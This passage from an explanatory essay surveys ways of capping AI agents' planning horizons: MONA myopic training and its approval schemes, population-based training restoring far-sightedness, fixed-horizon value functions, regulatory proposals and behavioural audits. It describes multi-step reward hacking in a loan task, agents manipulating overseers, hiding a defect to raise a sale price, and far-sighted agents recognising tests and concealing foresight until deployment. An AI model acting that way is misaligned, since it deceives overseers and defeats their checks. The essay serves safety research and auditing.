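A longer horizon does not always lead to a higher return. In one of the paper's decision problems, an agent that optimises one step gets a return of 91 and one that optimises two steps gets −91. An agent can also carry out a hack longer than M steps if the early part happens to earn high reward within M steps. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but they can't prove that myopic training rules out hacks of any given length.

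The effect of the cap also depends on what counts as one step. In MONA, a step ends when the environment responds or a reward arrives, so everything a language model writes before its next action belongs to a single step. The chunked reasoning model described earlier wrote as many as 140,000 tokens on one problem, and MONA would not limit how far ahead such a model thinks within a step. The MONA paper advises making steps so small that the agent cannot do unacceptable damage in any one of them, but notes that nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

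The evidence comes from simple settings. The two language-model environments have only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. They also built an auction environment in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried colluding but never settled on it, so the researchers could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

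### When approval restores the long horizon

The weak point of a myopic objective is the approval term. Suppose the overseer's approval is exactly the discounted value of the next state under the best possible behaviour:

A(s, a) = γV*(s′)

The MONA objective then becomes:

r(s, a) + γV*(s′)

The Bellman equation maximises this quantity. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA with this approval produces an optimal policy for the original task. In the workshop, selling would score 30.5 and building 32.8, the same as for a one-step planner with exact values. An agent trained with γ = 0 can therefore have an unlimited behavioural horizon.

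The overseer's values don't have to be optimal either. If approval comes from an expert's value function, the agent does at least as well as that expert from every state. For example, the coin-tossing policy for the workshop is worth 30.7, but an agent trained on its values builds at once and earns 32.8.

Farquhar and colleagues welcome these results as showing that MONA can train competent agents. The safety benefit depends on the source of the approval. If approval comes only from an overseer's predictions, training favours long-term plans that the overseer can understand, but if it comes from measured outcomes, training can also favour plans that work for reasons nobody has noticed.

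The researchers tested this in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of a model, which training no longer changed, and that copy made the loan decision. The resulting reward served as the approval for the summary, replacing a model's judgment of it. Because the frozen model made the later decisions, the agent could no longer coordinate with itself.

Multi-step hacking still returned, as the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality without any explicit mention of it. Training still optimised one step at a time, but the approval now contained the result of the next step.

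If μ is the frozen policy, the return from letting it finish the task from s′ is a sample of its value V^μ(s′). The immediate reward plus γ times this return estimates r(s, a) + γV^μ(s′), so the agent learns the best first action to take before μ takes over. Each round of training is myopic, but if the developer then freezes the improved agent and repeats the process, the sequence is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that reaches the optimal policy in small problems with exact values.

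Some process reward models are trained on how often an agent succeeds from an intermediate point. Using such a model's score as approval would also break MONA's rule, even though the score looks like a judgement about a single step.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The more the approval depends on outcomes, the more reward the agent can be expected to earn, and the greater the risk that it does so by hacking.

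| How the overseer sets the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action would help | The agent can only follow plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer must be able to see why the action helps |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
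| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward obtained | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality, and assigns credit as ordinary reinforcement learning does | The method is now ordinary reinforcement learning |

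The paper's main experiments use the second method, which its authors expect to be right in many cases. The frozen-model experiment uses the fourth, with a model in place of the overseer. All six methods are compatible with a training horizon of one step, so an auditor who checks only that setting can't tell which one was used.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test points between the extremes. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predicted probabilities.

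| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with the intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary reinforcement learning and exact approval come from data that the DeepMind team released, so they confirm the published result but don't independently replicate it. Heath attributes the low success rate with learned approval to too little training. That also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails to push even one box into the hole has had little chance to learn a longer trick. His classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is intended for cases where the overseer can't recognise hacking.

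### Ngo's objections and the replies

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo set out several objections to myopic training in 2020, before the MONA experiments. One is that it makes supervision harder, because someone has to judge each action in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people only have to recognise a good outcome, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. Training AlphaGo myopically would have required an overseer who already understood the advantages of its moves.

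Ngo also argued that the distinction between myopic and ordinary training is less deep than it looks. Let M(s, a) be the total score that a myopic agent receives for an action. Then M is also the optimal long-run value of that action for an ordinary agent with the following reward:

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in the next state)

In the workshop with exact approval, selling scores 30.5 and leads back to a state whose best score is 32.8, so the formula gives a reward of 30.5 − 0.9 × 32.8, or about 1. Building scores 32.8 and leads to a state whose best score is 36.45, so its reward is 32.8 − 0.9 × 36.45, or about 0. These are the workshop's original rewards, so both agents have the same optimal policy. Predicting distant consequences may help both agents, one to earn rewards and the other to work out what the overseer will approve of, so myopic training need not produce a network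 that thinks myopically.

Another objection is that the agent could manipulate its overseer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer scores each paragraph by predicting how the book will continue. If the planned novel contains effective propaganda, an overseer who predicts the book in enough detail to judge it may be influenced by the propaganda. Predicting in less detail is safer, but the overseer may then be unable to judge plans whose success depends on details.

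Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training does not guarantee myopic thinking, but he still defended training on approval. An agent rewarded for outcomes searches for whatever produces the most reward, so a small error in the reward can make a disastrous plan the best one available. He thought a small error in approval was much less likely to do this, since a person who sees the agent start to do something alarming can disapprove of that action. Ngo replied that a competitive agent needs an overseer who approves of actions because they lead to valuable outcomes, and that such approval would reward gaining power just as an ordinary reward does.

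Much of this disagreement is about whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences, and whether the overseer will be more capable than the agent. The MONA experiments don't settle either question, but they show that withholding credit for later rewards can prevent a hack when the feedback is otherwise identical. Ngo's formula does not contradict this, because it converts the approval into a special reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning in the experiments used the flawed rewards directly.

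Farquhar and colleagues accept several limits of their method:

- MONA agents will usually earn less measured reward. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance.
- MONA does nothing about single-step hacking. In the programming environment, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.
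- The agent may have long-range tendencies from other sources. Language models learn to write coherent paragraphs from training that predicts one token at a time, and a model with a particular "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

Because MONA reduces performance, they do not recommend it for most current systems and suggest trying better monitoring first. They make an exception where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable, because ordinary reinforcement learning against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to avoid detection.

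### A game against one's past self

Even when the reward contains no foresight, the rest of the training process may reintroduce a long horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both actions:

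| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperation is therefore the better long-run choice if γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0, the agent should defect every time, so cooperation is a sign that the cap has failed.

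Agents trained with a simple learning algorithm and γ = 0 almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of agents from the best 20 per cent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own learning rule still had γ = 0, but the selection process compared agents that had been playing for some time. An agent with a history of cooperating tends to earn more than one with a history of defecting, so selection favours it. The researchers found a similar effect in a prediction task, where models learned to make a worse prediction now because doing so made later targets easier to predict.

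Part of the explanation is that selection can operate over a longer period than the agent's own learning. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over several steps, agents again learned to cooperate, but they did not when the algorithm maximised reward over a single step.

But population-based training led to cooperation even with one-step intervals, so longer intervals can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training also exploits a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before and is benefiting from it. They tested this with Q-learning, using γ = 0 and no selection between agents. The algorithm estimated each action's value by averaging the rewards received for that action. A first defection after cooperating earns 0.5, but further defections earn −0.5 and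 pull the average back down. In three of five runs, the estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed close, and the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

This Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, ten agents mostly cooperated. All 30 agents started with an artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and with cooperation as their previous action. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. But when the failure did occur, it lasted, and some agents were still cooperating after 50,000 steps.

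The results with population-based training matter more for horizon caps, because developers routinely select between versions of a system. A developer who trains ten agents with γ = 0 and keeps the one that performs best over a month is doing a weak form of population-based training by hand. An auditor who wants to know the training horizon therefore has to ask how the developer chose the final model and its settings, as well as what discount factor the learning algorithm used.

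### Moving agents between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several agents learn in parallel in separate copies of the environment, and each moves to a different copy after every step. In the game, an agent that cooperates lowers its own reward, but the benefit goes to the agent that takes its place. Selection is then much less likely to favour cooperators.

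Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training. It was less effective with ten agents and selection after every step, when agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In every run of the Q-learning experiment, it prevented agents from mostly cooperating.

It failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. The recommender predicts which type of article a user will click on and shows an article of that type. Users become more interested in the types of article they see, and those who like what they see use the service more. The recommender can therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable.

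Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it changed users' interests more and shifted the user base faster. Above 60 per cent accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder.

The researchers think the method does not suit this environment because its copies become less alike over time. Each group of users develops different interests, so a recommender that moves to another group faces a different task. An agent that greatly changes its surroundings will tend to create this problem, and once deployed it may have only one environment to act in.

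## Which horizon caps hold, and how to test them

Some proposals for regulating AI agents would limit long-range planning or something closely related to it. They differ in what regulators would have to measure, and none directly measures how far ahead consequences influence an agent's choices.

### What the proposals would limit

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, make the strictest proposal. They want governments to stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to control the resources needed to build them. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this.

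The definition depends on what the planning is for, not on lookahead depth. A one-step planner with accurate long-range values would count as a long-term planning agent, as it should. But the definition gives no unit for measuring this kind of planning. Michael Cohen, the article's lead author, told Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast, that regulators could list dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources needed to produce them, possibly in training computation. He called this measure crude.

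The amount of computation an agent uses is easy to measure but only loosely related to its horizon. A few lines of arithmetic solve the workshop example exactly and give its agent an unlimited behavioural horizon. A huge network trained only to imitate people, however, might plan no further ahead than they do. Cohen would exempt pure imitators because he doesn't expect them to attempt anything radically superhuman.

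Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would instead limit how many actions an agent takes on its own before a person has to intervene. Osogami argues that training computation is a poor guide to agents that do much of their reasoning while they run. Computation at run time is hard to attribute, since agents can store results for later or learn to produce them in a single step, but actions are easier to observe. Regulators may allow sequences of T actions if experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

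This is the easiest of the proposed quantities to measure, but the result depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to other software, and leaving out individual tokens and internal reasoning. An agent limited to ten actions could then think for 100,000 tokens before each one. Tests also cover a smaller share of the possible action sequences as the limit rises. With ten possible actions, there are 100 million sequences of eight and a billion of nine, and tests can cover only a small fraction of either. Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to work towards the same result without coordinating, and lists reliable halting as an open question.

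In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose limiting three properties of a language model. Preference rigidity is how consistently it keeps the same preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking for guidance, and goal persistence is how long it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They propose using probes to measure each property from the model's activations, and altering those activations to adjust it. Regulators could then set different limits for different industries.

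The method is still a proposal, and Boddy and Joseph say it needs testing across different kinds of agent. None of the three properties is a planning horizon. An agent with low goal persistence might abandon a long project at the first obstacle, but it could still start one. The workshop agent with exact values needs no persistence, because it would work out the same far-sighted choice again at every step.

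In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list a short planning horizon among ways to make agents less dangerous, along with narrower knowledge, fewer permitted actions and a second AI that checks the agent's proposed actions. They expect any plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and take a long time. The list gives no way to measure the horizon. Their main proposal is "Scientist AI", a system that answers questions about the world and has no goals of its own.

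According to Osogami, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This threshold doesn't depend on planning, so a developer could shorten or lengthen an agent's lookahead without moving the model across it. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models.

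### What each cap leaves open

A developer can cap lookahead depth, the discount factor, training credit or run length. The table shows what remains possible under each cap on its own.

| Cap | Through a terminal value | Through replanning | Through learned habits | Through written state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead depth | Accurate estimates allow fully far-sighted choices, even at H = 1 | The agent can sustain a project indefinitely if each stage pays off within H steps | A trained policy can act for the long run without any search | The agent can follow a long plan one step at a time |
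| Discount factor | Very large distant rewards still count, and estimates trained with a higher γ restore the smaller ones | A payoff that is too distant to matter now gains weight as it gets closer | Habits copied from far-sighted people remain | The agent can follow a plan from a more patient planner |
| Training credit | Approval based on long-run outcomes restores the long horizon | A long project continues if the overseer rewards each stage | Pretraining and selection between versions can still produce long-range habits | The deployed agent can follow long plans that it reads |
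| Run length | The agent may work for results after its run if training taught it to value them | Replanning ends with the run | Habits work as usual until the run ends, and their effects can last longer | A later run can resume from notes or files |

To make any of these caps hold, a developer has to deal with every entry in its row. Written state is a problem in all four rows, and it matters most for language-model agents, which normally work from text that they or other people have written. A developer could delete an agent's notes after every step, but the agent would then lose its instructions and restrictions as well as its plans.

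### When the buyer looks ahead

People and institutions outside the agent can also make its present choices depend on outcomes beyond its planning horizon. Suppose the workshop agent can sell a half-built factory. It plans two steps ahead with no terminal value, so it would normally sell goods for 1 at each step and never build. After one step of construction, the project is worth 36.45 to a buyer who discounts at the same rate as the agent. Building now and selling the project at the next step is therefore worth 0.9 × 36.45 = 32.8, compared with 1.9 for two ordinary sales, so the agent builds.

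The agent never simulates the factory's income, because the buyer has already done so and the price reflects the result. The price doesn't have to be accurate, since any price above 2.11 changes the agent's choice. Holtman's claim that a short-horizon agent never sets long-term plans in motion fails here, even though every part of the agent stays within the cap.

The market also creates a problem that would not arise with a far-sighted owner. Because the agent gains nothing from the factory after the sale, it has a reason to hide a crack in the foundations if that would raise the price, and no reason to care if a wall later falls down.

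Share prices have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a company announces a project that will earn 1 million a year forever, starting in ten years. If investors believe the announcement and discount by 10 per cent a year, the company's value rises by about 4.2 million that day. An agent trained only on each day's change in the share price gets full credit for the announcement within its one-day horizon. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described a range of increasingly dangerous training signals, with training on a company's share price over several years near the top. Shortening that period to a day would remove less of the long-range incentive than it appears, because the price already reflects investors' expectations.

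Reputation can do this without a formal market. A supplier that keeps its promises may get better offers this week because customers expect it to keep them next year. With MONA, the developer can at least control how the overseer forms their approval, but developers usually can't control how customers or investors form theirs.

One remedy is to reward the agent only for goods it delivers within the cap, and to forbid it from selling unfinished projects or signing long contracts. This would exclude it from much ordinary business. Even without these rules, prices reflect only what buyers expect, so an agent that depends on them can profit from a long-term plan that buyers understand, or one they wrongly believe in, but not from one whose value nobody else recognises.

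### Removing or shortening the value estimate

The simplest way to make a cap on lookahead more reliable is to remove the terminal value, but this can hurt performance, as it did for the five-step planner in the workshop.

Long-range goals can still influence a capped planner after its terminal value is removed. If a trained policy suggests which actions to search, or breaks ties between them, its long-range habits can affect the plan. A running cost that measures distance to a faraway goal can guide even a one-step planner toward that goal. To rule out these influences, the developer would have to search every action sequence within the cap, break ties at random and check what the running cost rewards.

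A less drastic design keeps the value estimate but gives it a fixed horizon. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate value function for each number of steps. Let Vʰ(s) be the estimated reward over the next h steps from state s. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the update is:

Vʰ(s) ← Vʰ(s) + α [ r + γVʰ⁻¹(s′) − Vʰ(s) ]

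Each value estimate bootstraps only from the one with the next shorter horizon, down to V⁰, which is always zero. An ordinary value function instead bootstraps from itself, so a reward can affect the values of states any number of steps earlier.

In the workshop example, the factory's first payment enters V¹ at the factory as 5, then V² at the last construction stage as 4.5, V³ at the middle stage as 4.05 and V⁴ at the first stage as 3.65. It could enter the workshop's own estimate only through V⁵. If the longest horizon is four steps, the decision to build never gets credit for the payment, however long the agent trains.

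The design can also work with search. De Asis and colleagues derive a version that adds up n observed rewards and then estimates the remaining h − n steps, so the total still covers h steps. Likewise, a planner that simulates H steps and ends with Vʰ has a reach of H + h. In the workshop, an agent builds once its reach is six steps, so a planner with H = 3 sells if h = 2 and builds if h = 3. To keep a promised five-step cap with a three-step search, a developer can let the value estimate cover at most two steps.

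An auditor can use the numbers alone to partly check whether an estimate has a fixed horizon. If no single reward exceeds 5 and γ is 0.9, a two-step estimate can't exceed 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. An ordinary value function would value the factory at 50 and fail the check. Passing would not prove that the horizon is fixed, because a small contribution from the far future could fit under the limit.

De Asis and colleagues point out that if two estimates assume the same policy and their horizons differ by one step, subtracting the shorter from the longer gives the expected reward at the added step. Building the factory is worth 3.28 over five steps and 6.23 over six, and the difference of 2.95 is the factory's second payment after discounting. An auditor could use such differences to see which future step makes an action attractive.

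### What a fixed horizon costs

The computation and memory needed to learn a value for every horizon grow roughly in proportion to the longest horizon. For an agent that only predicts rewards, De Asis and colleagues reduce both by learning only some horizons, such as every eighth, and adding up eight observed rewards at a time. With a horizon of 64 steps, this takes 15 operations per step instead of 64. The shortcut requires approximations if the agent also uses the values to choose actions, because each horizon can then have a different best action.

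The larger loss comes from ignoring rewards beyond the horizon. If no reward exceeds 1, the rewards after the first h steps are worth at most γʰ/(1 − γ) in total. At γ = 0.99 and h = 64, that is about 53 out of a possible 100.

Yet a fixed horizon can improve performance. De Asis and colleagues tested one in a slippery maze, where a random move replaced the agent's choice 75 per cent of the time and every step carried a penalty of 1. The shortest route to the exit was 14 steps. Agents with an eight-step horizon did badly, as expected, since every route from the start has the same total penalty of 8 over eight steps. But agents with a horizon of 16 did considerably better than those with 32 or 48, because predictions over more steps added random variation that made learning harder.

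They also trained a neural network with a 64-step horizon to land a simulated spacecraft and compared it with DQN, a standard form of deep Q-learning. Over 30 runs of each, the fixed-horizon agent improved more steadily and its results varied less. With γ = 1, DQN's value estimates immediately diverged, while the fixed-horizon agent could still learn. Developers could therefore adopt this design just for its stability.

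The same design makes the cap easy to raise. A developer can add a 65th horizon that learns from the 64th, without retraining the first 64. De Asis and colleagues present this as an advantage, but a regulator would have to recheck the longest horizon after every update. A fixed-horizon value function also doesn't remove habits the agent learned elsewhere or notes it reads.

### Ending runs without carrying anything over

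Bengio and colleagues propose starting a fresh instance of their Scientist AI for every question, to try to prevent it from building up a long-term goal. The system keeps no memory between questions and always gives the same answer to the same question. It could become an agent if its developers fed its answers and new observations into the next question, which is how most language-model agents work.

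A hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of a question. Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving out any mention of the AI or, where that isn't possible, telling the AI to assume that it has no connection to the outside world. If each run starts fresh, it has to finish its task without anything carried over from earlier runs. This would hold back an agent like IterResearch, which did much better on hard web questions when it could carry its report through more turns.

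Deleting the agent's memory doesn't make it indifferent to what happens after the run. If its training algorithm bootstrapped at the end of each run, the agent learned to value the states that follow. It might use its last step to leave a half-built factory or an email for whoever comes next. To prevent this, training has to assign zero value to everything after the run ends.

In his interview with Kraus, Michael Cohen describes Boxed Myopic AI, a design in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward in the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode and then opens the door. A sufficiently intelligent agent would predict how its actions affect the world outside, but those effects would come too late to change its reward.

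Cohen accepts that such an agent couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency, which would rule out some uses. The agent has no incentive to influence events outside the room, but what it tells the person can still affect those events after the person leaves. It also has an incentive to influence the person while the door is shut.

The outside world can store progress too. Suppose each run of the workshop agent lasts five steps and the agent values nothing afterwards. The agent never starts a factory, because the run would end after a single payment. But if a person starts the factory and a new run takes over when the first payment is two steps away, finishing it is clearly worthwhile. The cap only prevents the agent from starting the project. People who give short-run agents successive pieces of a large project can therefore put together a long plan that none of the runs would have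 begun.

### Testing with a payoff beyond the cap

For a simple planner, an auditor can read H and h in the code and check how the values were trained. A neural network has no such settings for its internal foresight or habits, so the auditor has to get some of the evidence from its behaviour. The auditor could run two versions of a task, one with a payoff just beyond the cap and one without it, and see whether the agent's choices differ.

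The two versions have to be identical within the cap. For a supposed cap of four steps, the workshop works unchanged, because the first payment arrives at the fifth step. The finished factory pays 5 per step in one version and nothing in the other. The table shows how four kinds of agent would behave.

| Agent | Factory pays 5 | Factory pays 0 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step planner with no terminal value | Sells | Sells | Consistent with the cap |
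| One-step planner with values learned separately in each version | Builds | Sells | The cap has failed |
| Network with a fixed habit of building | Builds | Builds | The choice doesn't change, but the agent gives up income for no reward within the cap |
| Far-sighted agent that recognises the test and hides its foresight | Sells | Sells | Looks the same as the four-step planner |

As the habitual builder shows, the auditor also has to compare the agent's choice with the best choice within four steps. An unchanged choice is consistent with the cap only if the two match. Agents with learned values need time to learn in each version, since a one-step planner that kept its old values would go on building after the factory stopped producing rewards.

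The test also needs a control in which construction is shorter and payments begin at the third step. The four-step planner should build in this version. If it still sells, it may not have understood the task, and its earlier choice to sell is weak evidence about its horizon.

The auditor should also vary the size and delay of the payoff. An agent with γ = 0.6 would not give up 1 now for a reward of 5 in 20 steps, but it would for one of about 27,000. Testing only the smaller reward would make a low discount factor look like a firm cap.

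Some of the earlier experiments come close to this test. In the prisoner's dilemma against one's past self, the benefit of cooperating comes just beyond the cap of an agent with γ = 0. In one test of the simulated humanoid, every reward lay beyond the planner's lookahead.

If the agent fails, the auditor can repeat the test, removing one possible cause at a time. They can set the terminal value to zero, delete the agent's notes or fix the price of half-built factories. If the difference between the two versions disappears when the notes are deleted, the notes contained the information. Habits are harder to isolate, because removing them usually means retraining the network.

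### What a passed test would not show

Agents often act partly at random, so the auditor needs many runs of each version. Detecting a rise in building from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200 runs of each, if the auditor accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real effect. Even if an agent never makes the long-range choice in 300 runs, the true rate could be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that faces that choice a million times after deployment could act on the distant payoff 10,000 times.

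Passing a test is also evidence only about the carriers that were present. A test in a sandbox with no buyers can't show whether the agent would start building if it could sell the project. A test with factories also doesn't show how the agent would treat a different kind of distant payoff, since a value network may have learned about one kind and not the other.

The most serious limitation is that an agent may recognize the test. In the interview with Kraus, Cohen warns that tests may work for years on agents that can't tell they are being tested, then fail on the first ones that can. Osogami adds that an agent might behave harmlessly until a set date after deployment.

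This objection applies less to an agent whose cap really works. Behaving well now in order to do something else after deployment is itself a plan for a payoff beyond the cap, so a short-sighted agent has no reason to carry it out. But a failure to find long-range behaviour can't establish that the agent is short-sighted, because a far-sighted agent may produce the same result. The test is better at showing that a cap has failed than that it holds. (An agent could also have learned in training to recognise and pass tests out of habit, without any plan.)

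### The case for imperfect caps

A cap can fail some of these tests and still reduce risk. The LessWrong commenter thinks danger rises gradually as training depends more on outcomes and measures them over longer periods. On this view, shortening a horizon from a year to a week is useful even if some long-range influence remains.

The best argument for partial caps is that the value estimates and habits they leave in place are less precise in new situations. These reflect the situations in an agent's training, whereas an explicit search can put together a sequence of actions the agent has never tried. The robot arm had trouble with rods at unfamiliar angles, and MuZero played Go much worse without search. A first attempt to escape human control would probably also be new to the agent.

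Small losses of precision add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has ten stages and fails if the agent gets any of them wrong. If the agent has a 99 per cent chance of success at each stage, the plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If a cap lowers that chance to 90 per cent, the plan succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. An agent that can recover from mistakes would lose less.

Some dangerous tendencies don't require a precise plan. Money, access and spare computing power are useful in many ordinary tasks, so training could teach an agent to collect them without any particular purpose. Capping the search would not remove that habit. Errors in the value estimates can also make an agent start harmful projects that a longer search would have rejected.

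Shorter runs make oversight easier in a more direct way. Osogami argues that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length, even though many long sequences are harmless. If an agent can choose from ten actions at each step, a reviewer who steps in after five steps faces 100,000 possible sequences, compared with 10 billion after ten. Frequent reviews also limit how much work anyone has to undo. But they take up people's time, and Osogami accepts that the proposal would slow the growth of AI autonomy, which is part of its purpose.

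Combining caps can help if they fail for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues apply this principle to the Scientist AI by restricting both its goals and its possible actions, although they think either restriction alone would prevent most loss-of-control risks. A fixed-horizon value function and a limit on run length could likewise compensate for each other's weaknesses. Combining a short search with a small context window would add less protection if the same long-range training had shaped both the agent's values and the notes it writes.

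Capping an agent's lookahead can make its reasons harder to inspect, a drawback that capping its run length doesn't share. When an agent plans 20 steps ahead with an explicit model, people can inspect the predicted steps and see what it is trying to achieve. If a developer cuts the search to one step and trains a better value network to compensate, the agent may be just as far-sighted, but the only visible trace of its reasons is a single number for each action.
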